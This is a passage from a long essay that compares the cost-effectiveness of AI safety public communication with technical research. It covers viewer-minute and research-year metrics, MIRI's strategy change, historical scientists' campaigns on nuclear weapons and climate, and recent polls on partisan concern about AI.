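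The list also includes only channels that survived long enough for someone to notice them. Suppose one new channel in five reaches 250 QAVMs per dollar, and the other four reach 10 before they close. A donor who funds all five equally gets 58 per dollar, but the list would show only the channel that reached 250.

Mox used a past average this way when it advertised a fellowship for twenty emerging creators, saying that each dollar spent on AI safety videos had yielded about 120 viewer minutes. That figure may fairly describe the established channels, but it is weak evidence of what beginners would achieve on a paid, full-time, three-month programme.

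Subtracting a channel's income from its costs creates a different problem. Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so Abramovitch divided its minutes by the remaining $250,000, which tripled its score. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score even though it needed no donations. Abramovitch admits that this case somewhat breaks his formula.

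Some of these gaps would be cheap to fill. On Manifund, a Berkeley student asked for $14,800 to hold eight watch parties of ten people each, see what viewers understood and followed up on, and pay trained raters to score about 50 videos. The results would be better than one analyst's guesses, though eighty people in Berkeley aren't typical viewers. Abramovitch and Chen's planned comparison with research may be further off. In April 2026, Chen wrote in a discussion titled *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that Manifund had no other such analyses in the pipeline.

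### The price of a year of research

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) had already used a comparable unit for research, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field who is at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to protect AI models from inputs designed to fool them.

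The Center estimates the QARYs from each person a programme reaches as

scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

where the integral runs over the 60 years after the programme starts. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

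In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists and gives each a 1% chance of switching from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Ignoring discounts, the programme produces 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center then applied the full model to three programmes it had run at a leading machine learning conference: a prize for detecting trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in an AI model), a workshop and a social. It compared them with paying a talented scientist or doctoral student to research trojans. The Center estimated that the social, which cost $5,200, yielded 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 170 times as many as paying the scientist.

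The social cost about $15 a guest, and the Center for AI Safety assumed that it would make each guest's later research very slightly more relevant for years. Its staff chose many of the inputs after only brief thought, and they warn that socials don't scale well. They also found that choosing between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold. QARYs therefore have much the same weakness as QAVMs, since uncertain weights can make a cheap event look extraordinarily cost-effective. The estimate doesn't mean that safety funders should spend everything on socials.

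### The missing exchange rate

QAVMs measure attention and QARYs measure work, so neither measures how far a project reduces risk. The Center's QARYs include only what a programme adds, while Abramovitch and Chen's QAVMs include every minute, even from people who would otherwise have watched another video about AI risk. The Center also discounts later research, whereas a minute watched in ten years would count the same as one watched today.

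To compare videos with research, a donor would need an exchange rate K, the number of QAVMs that reduce risk as much as one QARY. If videos yield V QAVMs per dollar and research yields R QARYs per $1 million, videos are the better buy when K is below 1,000,000 × V / R.

If V is 200, a typical good channel, and R is 170, the Center's figure for paying a scientist, the threshold is about 1.2 million QAVMs, or 20,000 hours. Since a QARY is 2,000 hours of research, paying the scientist is the better use of money if one hour of standard research does more good than ten hours of a random person watching Miles. I doubt anyone has a reliable intuition about how those compare.

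The threshold depends heavily on where the research money goes:

| Use of the research money | QARYs per $1 million | Research is better if an hour of it does more good than this much viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student for five years | 35 | 48 hours |
| Scientist for one year | 170 | 10 hours |
| Trojan prize | 390 | 4 hours |
| Workshop | 3,300 | 30 minutes |
| Social | 29,000 | 3 minutes |

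The threshold depends just as much on the videos. If V is 16, which is the score of Trazzi's clips with corrected data and Abramovitch's weights, the scientist's threshold falls from 10 hours to 47 minutes.

Counting recruits is one possible way to convert between the units. Suppose the three people who told Abramovitch that Miles brought them into AI safety would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. Suppose also that all three are average scientists working on trojans, which the Center considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With the 20% discount, each career is worth at most about 45 QARYs. Together, the three would produce at most about 135 QARYs for the $1 million Abramovitch attributes to Miles, not far below the 170 from hiring a scientist directly.

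There are surely more than three such recruits, since Abramovitch just happened to come across these. But some of them would have found the field anyway, and their salaries are an additional cost. The calculation also leaves out voters and officials, for whom nobody has a comparable figure. Most advocates of public communication care far more about these groups than about recruits.

### MIRI's change of strategy

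MIRI has shifted its own staff and money from technical research towards communications and governance. For most of its history it worked on how to build AI systems far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It began a new, engineering-heavy research push in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the push had largely failed. MIRI began to scale back alignment research around then and turned to communications and governance in 2023. Its main aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It intends its public communication to help bring that about, and it gives research a lower priority.

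MIRI gives two main reasons. It thinks alignment research, both its own and other people's, has gone far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe it considers extremely likely unless governments intervene. And in 2023 the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time calling for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

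For a long time, the prevailing view at MIRI was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only encourage people to build it faster. By 2023, many of the staff thought so much money and attention had already gone into AI that keeping quiet no longer helped.

MIRI changed what it worked on but kept spending about as much as before. It hired communications specialists and built a technical governance team, while still supporting some alignment research. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020 and the low in 2022, and projected $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 to $7 million for 2025. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its funding update doesn't give a headcount or divide the budget between these activities, so we can't calculate how much money moved from research to communication.

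The switch also took time. When a reader complained that the update for 2024 said very little about what MIRI had done that year, a member of the communications team agreed. Much of the year's energy had gone into hiring, setting up teams, moving to a bigger office and starting long projects. MIRI's output per dollar would have looked terrible at that point. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI in nine years. By that estimate, a year of preparation used up a substantial part of the time left.

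The largest of those projects was Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but was giving his own opinion, called it a slam dunk. A forum user asked how MIRI could tell that its successes had achieved their goals, and that the goals were valuable. Sabien didn't offer a measure, but said that MIRI tries many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, and doesn't justify each one exhaustively. He added that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

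That is a reasonable way to look for rare, large successes, but it makes them hard to recognise. The best measurement of MIRI's 2026 outreach is the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, where the average risk estimate of 89 people rose by about six points.

QAVMs wouldn't show whether the money was well spent. To match a channel that gets 200 QAVMs per dollar, a MIRI budget of $6.75 million would have to produce 1.35 billion. If 100,000 people each spent six hours on the book (an invented number), that would be 36 million minutes, and each minute would need a weight of nearly 40. But with Abramovitch's weight of a billion for the President, 81 seconds of the President's attention would be enough. For an organisation that mainly wants to influence governments, the result depends almost entirely on how many powerful people it reaches and how much weight they get.

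### Which of MIRI's reasons apply to other groups

Other organisations may not have MIRI's reasons for switching from research to communication. Sabien thinks MIRI's failed research push was the right bet, but says it produced essentially nothing. A group in that position gives up little by stopping its research, so switching is an improvement even if its communication is only somewhat useful. A group whose experiments are going well would give up much more.

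MIRI could also change direction because it had large donations from 2020 and 2021, didn't need to hold a fundraiser, and had two authors who had been making the case for years. A laboratory that depends on one research grant after another couldn't spend a year preparing, and it probably doesn't have an advocate as experienced as Yudkowsky.

MIRI's pessimism about alignment applies to everyone's research, and most of the disagreement is about whether that pessimism is right. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk by ten percentage points if it finished in time, and a campaign would cut it by two. Someone who gives the research a 10% chance of finishing in time expects it to cut the risk by one point and should choose the campaign. Someone who gives it a 50% chance expects a cut of five points and should choose the research, even if the two agree completely about public opinion.

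Any group could cite the receptiveness of the public and policymakers as a reason to invest in communication. If senators will listen to MIRI, they will probably listen to others with the same message. But each additional group adds less once officials have heard the argument several times, and MIRI received some of its attention in 2023 because it was early.

Even at MIRI the decision wasn't unanimous. One staff member supported a short-term push on communication and policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person expected technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision-makers in AI laboratories to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers to produce that evidence.

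## Checking what followed earlier scientists' campaigns

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced much the same choice as MIRI. In 1945 many of them put research aside to campaign for international control of the technology. Within a year they had helped pass a domestic law, but they never secured an international agreement. People cite this episode, and later ones about nuclear winter and climate change, both for and against public campaigns.

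To use a case as evidence, we need to know what the scientists did, what they wanted, what happened, and what would have happened anyway. Historians can usually establish the first three, but have to guess at the fourth. Suppose a law had a 60% chance of passing without a campaign and an 80% chance with one. If it passes after a campaign, the chance that the campaign made the difference is only one in four, though the campaigners will probably take the credit. Failures can mislead too. A campaign that raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 5% may be well worth running, even though it will almost certainly fail.

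Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that the atomic case is to some extent a sample of one, because a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They suggest focusing less on the outcome than on events along the way, such as an official changing his mind, and on what he had heard just before.

### The atomic scientists and Congress

On October 3, 1945, two months after Hiroshima, President Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control of all atomic energy and punished violations of its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a general and a lawyer working with the War Department had written the bill to keep the military in charge after the war.

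Many of the scientists were appalled. Garisto recounts in an article for the American Physical Society that the four main Manhattan Project sites agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. About thirty scientists lobbied there between October and December, while others gave interviews, radio talks and speeches. They also formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists and had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In December a group in Chicago started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

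Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement that put civilians in control. The Senate passed it unanimously in June, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

This is about as good as historical evidence for a campaign's effect gets. The May-Johnson bill had the support of the president and the army. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it along with the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who were leaders among the scientists, considered it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It is hard to see who would have stopped the bill that autumn if the junior scientists had not campaigned against it. They did have some help from Truman's budget officials, who disliked a commission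 that the president could not easily control, and from McMahon, an ambitious newcomer looking for an issue.

The episode is less useful for separating the effects of public communication from those of lobbying, because the scientists did both at once. Their dinners with senators may have mattered more than their radio talks, or the talks may have been why the senators came.

They also got only part of what they wanted. After newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been operating in North America, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions of McMahon's bill. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. The scientists had opposed the earlier bill partly because it threatened ten years in prison, so on this point the Act was harsher than the bill it replaced.

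### International control

The scientists' larger aim was to put atomic weapons under some kind of world authority. The standard history of their movement is Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), which reconstructs their debates from archives and interviews, according to an article on Portside. Smith had lived at Los Alamos, where her husband worked on the bomb, and had later been an assistant editor of the Bulletin, so she had excellent access to the scientists and presumably some sympathy for them.

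Even so, she credited Bush and Conant, not the public campaign, with putting international control on the government's agenda. She said this in a 1982 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, published as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, got the idea from them during the war, before the public knew about the bomb.

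Public pressure probably did affect what happened next. Zaidi and Dafoe report that domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945. But he did so before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks this weakened his bargaining position.

Oppenheimer had meanwhile lost his own access to the president. In October 1945 he told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman wanted nothing to do with him after that. Melillo (2023) describes in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* how the scientists turned to the public instead. In an October 1945 poll, only 17% of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, but 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use them.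 The wording of the question mattered, as it does in polls about AI.

In February 1946 William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, asked the advertising industry's public service council for a national campaign. From late summer, announcers and hosts read the campaign's messages on some of the country's most popular radio programmes, including Bob Hope's. In one message, listeners heard that they were sitting on "a keg of dynamite". The campaign urged people to read newspapers, form discussion groups and stay informed, but did not name a bill to support or an official to write to. The scientists disagreed about what to ask for, and they couldn't raise the money for a pamphlet that would have explained more.

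Melillo regards this as a missed opportunity to make Truman keep negotiating with the Soviet Union, but the dates make that doubtful. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his plan for international control in June 1946, and the Soviets answered with an incompatible one within days. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of that year, before the first message went on air, Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement.

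They also think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin wanted his own bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets, and many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If so, better radio scripts would have made no difference, and we can learn little from the failure about whether public campaigns work.

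#### What the public knew in 1946

The scientists assumed that people who understood the danger would demand control of it. Einstein wrote that they had to carry the facts to "the village square". Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946 that came close to testing this assumption. By then 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and almost all of them thought it immensely destructive. But half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

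Only one in seven of the people who weren't worried about the bomb gave a reason to think there was nothing to fear, such as that no other country could make one. Most said that they couldn't do anything about it, that they were too busy, or that it was the government's job to worry. One man didn't see why he should think about the bomb when he was picking apples for a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed.

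People also did not always connect the facts they had. Most opponents of United Nations control had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, which was the scientists' main reason for wanting control. Eberhart concluded that simply repeating such facts would not necessarily make people much more concerned. The scientists had put most of their effort into explaining the part of the problem that people already understood, but the public lacked other important information. A third of Americans could not say what the United Nations was for, and many of those who could thought that "control" meant giving foreigners the secret of the bomb.

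#### Where the scientists' time went

Campaigning unexpectedly drew American scientists' attention away from their government's plan for international control of atomic energy. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, scientists in 1946 put far more thought and energy into civilian control at home than into examining that plan. The plan relied on "denaturing", or adding another isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. The idea was speculative at the time and never worked as the planners had hoped.

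Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless suggest that experts may contribute most by shaping political discussions, rather than by doing slightly more research. This is close to the claim that researchers under-invest in communication. But Zaidi and Dafoe's strongest example is Oppenheimer, who was advising a committee in private. He wrote most of the American plan because the officials working with him knew very little about atomic energy, and the plan's main flaw was technical.

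### Fallout and the test ban

Public fear seems to have had more influence on nuclear testing. In March 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists warned that strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was falling on pastures and getting into milk. Government officials played down the danger, but newspapers covered it and activist groups organised around it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

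The historian Paul Boyer judges in *Fallout* (1998) that public fear played "a crucial role" in creating the pressure for that treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* names limits on testing as one of two cases in which scientists clearly influenced policy, the other being missile defence. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had their own reasons for wanting the treaty. They had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to develop bombs.

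The treaty also addressed the fallout in milk that the public feared, but not the danger of nuclear war. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, and the world's arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years. Much of the public's interest faded once the fallout stopped. Anger about data centers or chatbots will probably lead to laws about those things, rather than the laws against extinction risk that some campaigners hope for.

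### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five scientists, later known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated that the smoke from a nuclear war could keep much of the land below freezing for months. *Science* published their paper on December 23, but Carl Sagan, one of the five, had already described the findings on October 30 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The next day, Halloween, he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished it were "only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*).

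In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so the superpowers had far more weapons than they could need for deterrence. In a longer article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He thought there was a rough threshold below which no war could cause a nuclear winter. His demand was much more specific than the one the atomic scientists had made in 1946.

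#### Going public early

The campaign was well organised. According to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the conference organisers had hired a public relations firm in April, six months before the *Parade* article. Critics thought Sagan was using publicity to settle a scientific question before other scientists could check the findings.

The complaint is partly fair, because readers of Parade had the conclusion nearly eight weeks before most scientists had the published calculations. But other scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in April, and Science had accepted the paper before Sagan went to Parade, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. He could have avoided some of the criticism with little harm by waiting until December, since no vote or negotiation depended on those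 eight weeks.

The larger problem was that the results changed. TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and so leaves out the winds and oceans that would spread heat. Over the next few years, other researchers using three-dimensional models found much milder cooling, and two of them suggested that "nuclear fall" would be a better name. Russell Seitz, a long-standing critic, adds in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) that TTAPS overestimated the smoke. Since 2007, Alan Robock and others have used modern climate models and again found severe and lasting cooling, though their critics still dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. So Sagan may have been roughly right about the danger, but he presented an early estimate with more confidence than it deserved.

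#### Did it influence the leaders?

NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says in *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* that the Parade article had 10 million American readers and changed the argument over whether either side could win a nuclear war. But Ronald Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

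Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985. He compared it to the volcanic eruption that had caused snow in summer in the 1800s, and said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no winner. But his administration did not adopt Sagan's policy. The following month, the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was one more reason for deterrence and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles.

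The best evidence of influence comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus" to act. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and the number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80% since 1986.

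Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and a former leader may prefer to remember science and morality rather than a failing economy. Even if we take him at his word, he was crediting the models, and he didn't need Parade to hear about them because Soviet scientists had run their own calculations and physicists were advising him directly. Frank von Hippel (2021), in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, recalls working with those physicists when he chaired the Federation of American Scientists. On this evidence, nuclear winter supports the case for technical research and private advice at least as much as the case for public communication.

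Sagan's effect on American opinion is also hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time. A campaign to freeze the production of nuclear weapons drew about a million people to Central Park in June 1982. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, three weeks after the Parade article. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, Lawrence Badash (2009) traces the rise and fall of the idea of nuclear winter through the research, the publicity and the politics of the Reagan years, which he treats as acting together. That seems right, and it means nobody can say how much the publicity contributed by itself.

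#### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, as war with Iraq approached, Sagan and some of his colleagues warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could rise high enough to spread around the world, disrupt the monsoon and damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Persian Gulf went black at midday and the temperature fell by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out of the air. The harvests in Asia were unaffected. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

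The fires were only a partial test of nuclear winter, because smoke from a burning city might rise higher than smoke from hundreds of separate wells in a desert. But that difference was also a reason not to make the forecast so publicly. Anyone who remembers that Sagan predicted a disaster and was wrong has some reason to trust his other predictions less. I don't know of any survey that measured whether people did.

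### Climate change

Climate scientists have been warning the public for much longer than AI researchers have. In June 1988 James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not natural variation, and newspapers around the world reported it. Governments founded the IPCC that year. The IPCC has since published six rounds of reports, and the public has also heard about climate change through films, school lessons, open letters and many interviews.

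Americans' concern about global warming has risen and fallen. Gallup polls found that 35% worried about it "a great deal" in 1989, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. The evidence for warming grew stronger throughout that period, so the supply of good information can't explain the fall between 1989 and 2011.

In 2012 the sociologist Robert Brulle and two colleagues combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 to see what affected public concern about climate change. Statements and votes by politicians mattered most, along with the state of the economy. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed the politicians. Publishing scientific information for the public had very little effect. The study looked at short-term changes over nine years, so it would miss an effect that built up over decades. The politicians had presumably also learned about climate change from scientists.

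The record on policy is just as mixed. Governments agreed a climate convention in 1992, only four years after Hansen testified. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. Congress passed its first large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, then cut short many of the law's tax credits in 2025. Global fossil fuel emissions have risen by about two-thirds since 1988.

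Emissions might have risen more without the scientists. Their communication may have helped through a few countries where public concern was high. Germany's Greens entered the national government in 1998, and from 2000 a new law guaranteed generous prices for solar power. This created a market for solar panels, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, learned to make them far more cheaply. If the Greens were elected because of public concern, that concern helped lower the cost of clean energy even for people who have never worried about the climate. But engineers also had to improve the panels, so it would be difficult to divide the credit.

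### The deficit model

Many scientists have assumed that people ignore or reject their warnings because the public doesn't know enough science, and that explaining the science will solve the problem. Critics call this assumption the deficit model, where the deficit is the public's lack of knowledge. They often trace it to a 1985 report in which the Royal Society argued that a better understanding of science would improve public and private decisions.

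One of the best-known criticisms comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists told the farmers that a ban on selling contaminated sheep would last three weeks, but restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. The scientists had relied on measurements from clay soils, and caesium behaves differently in the acid, peaty soils of the hills. The farmers knew their land and had offered advice that officials ignored, so they had good reasons for their distrust, which a leaflet about radiation would not have addressed.

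In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the people who knew most about science and were best with numbers were slightly less worried about climate change on average than others, and the most divided along cultural lines. If a lack of knowledge explained why people weren't worried, this group should have been the most worried. Kahan's explanation is that people use their knowledge to defend what their own group believes. The study was a survey, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that teaching people science would make them more partisan.

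Information has done somewhat better in experiments. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found that reading 400 words on how greenhouse gases trap heat made Americans, including conservatives, more likely to accept that people are warming the planet. In a study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, published in 2024, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They then estimated the level of agreement much more accurately, but their belief in climate change and their worry about it rose very slightly, and their support for public action didn't detectably change.

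Information can therefore correct a specific mistake, particularly when people have not yet taken sides, and critics of the deficit model who seem to conclude that it is useless are wrong. But the effect shrinks at each step from knowledge to worry to support for a policy, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1946. Governments have also acted on dangers that the public hardly understood. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, yet surveys in the 1990s found many Americans confusing the ozone hole with global warming. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, which probably helped more than any amount of public understanding would have.

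### Comparing the campaigns

| Campaign | Who spoke | What they asked for | Officials at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Junior bomb scientists, against some of their leaders | Defeat of one bill, then passage of another | President against, some senators in favour | President switched in two months, law in ten |
| International control, 1945–47 | Famous physicists and the Federation | World control, in no agreed form | Some American interest, Stalin unwilling | Talks failed by the end of 1946 |
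| Nuclear fallout, from 1954 | Scientists and activist groups | An end to testing | Denied the danger | Partial ban after nine years |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | A small group led by one celebrity | Very deep cuts in arsenals | Reagan already thought nuclear war unwinnable | Missile treaty after four years, for disputed reasons |
| Climate, from 1988 | Thousands of scientists, often through the IPCC | Targets that changed over time | Varied by country and party | Convention after four years, emissions still rising decades later |

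The campaign with the clearest demand got the quickest result. Congress was considering a bill at the time, so the scientists could tell senators exactly what to vote against. The 1946 radio campaign had famous supporters and a large audience but gave listeners nothing in particular to do. This fits the petition experiments, in which helping people plan an action did more than giving them facts.

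A specific demand isn't enough, though, since Sagan's was specific and neither government adopted it as he proposed. Officials' initial receptiveness also predicts less than one might expect. Truman opposed the scientists in October 1945, but he changed his mind faster than anyone else in the table. It may matter more that Congress could create a civilian commission without Soviet consent. Every other campaign needed the consent of at least one foreign government, and so does MIRI's.

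Five cases are too few to establish any of this. They differ in so many ways that one could easily fit a different rule to them, such as that scientists succeed when the harm is visible, or when it is cheap to fix.

### Warnings that went unheard

The table is also skewed toward cases that people remember because something happened or a celebrity was involved. Suppose scientists issue 100 public warnings and 10 lead to a change in policy. If historians write about nine of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader of those histories will think that warnings work half the time.

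Some of the forgotten campaigns were private. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control before the bomb was ready. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the main impression he made was that he might be a security risk, though he left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression on the president. Churchill thought him close to "mortal crimes" for discussing the subject with Soviet citizens.

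In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists in Chicago recommended demonstrating the bomb to the world over an uninhabited area before using it in war. Franck took their report to Washington, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A month later Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition that never reached Truman. These failures show that a private warning needs more than a distinguished author to succeed, but they can't show that publicity would have worked better, because secrecy kept the scientists from going to the public. Bush and Conant succeeded with Stimson because they already worked for the government and saw him regularly.

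Public warnings can be ignored just as completely. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It published its report under an alarming title and asked governments to make specific preparations. Few had done much when Covid-19 appeared about three months later. No campaign could have achieved much in three months, but similar groups had been giving similar warnings for years.

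The table also omits warnings that proved wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who spoke alongside Sagan at the 1983 conference, had written in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. His book sold millions of copies. Any estimate of how often officials should act on a scientist's warning has to include his.

A historian could get a fairer sample, one that includes forgotten warnings, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which has published warnings since 1945. She could pick 100 articles at random from those in which the writer calls for a particular policy, then record whether any government adopted it within ten years and whether the danger was real. Where a government did adopt the policy, she could check official records for signs that anyone in power had read or heard the argument. The sample would still lean towards nuclear weapons and towards writers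 the Bulletin would publish.

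## Estimating the harms of public warnings

Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires may have made some people trust him less. Critics expect warnings about AI to do more damage, by splitting opinion along party lines, drawing attention away from present harms, speeding up the technology or provoking violence. In the worked example with 1,000 researchers and 100 communicators, these harms lower b, the weight of communication. If b/a would be 0.2 without them, harms half as large as the benefits reduce it to 0.1, and the deficit disappears.

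Critics who blame public warnings for harm need to know what would have happened without the warnings, and so do campaigners who take credit for a law.

### Splitting opinion by party

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, but only 44% of conservatives. If a cause becomes associated with one party, politicians in the other can gain by opposing it. An international agreement on superintelligence would be especially vulnerable to such opposition, because the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote.

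Other surveys have found much less division. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. In October 2025, Travis M.'s *Study Report* asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence. Political views did not predict overall concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, and no different on the other 14 problems. The participants came from an online recruitment site, so they may not represent the country, and a sample that small could miss a modest gap.

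Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a gap of only five points on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative, but a gap of 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate it. Two polls from late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), also found large gaps.

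| Poll | Statement | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | +5 |
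| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has regulated AI too little | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Despite the partisan split, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. A majority of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast and that the government had regulated it too little.

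#### Did researchers cause it?

The timing suggests that researchers were not the main cause of the gap in concern between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, when the extinction statement was in the news, conservatives were if anything more concerned than liberals. By April 2026, before the July open letter and Coxon's resignation, a similar question already showed a nine-point gap in the other direction. Conservative concern hardly changed over this period, which is some evidence that the warnings did not put conservatives off, though their concern might otherwise have risen as liberal concern did.

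Politicians gave voters plenty of other reasons to divide. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026, after the White House changed hands. For Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the gap was one point. Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, as one would expect under a Republican president, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

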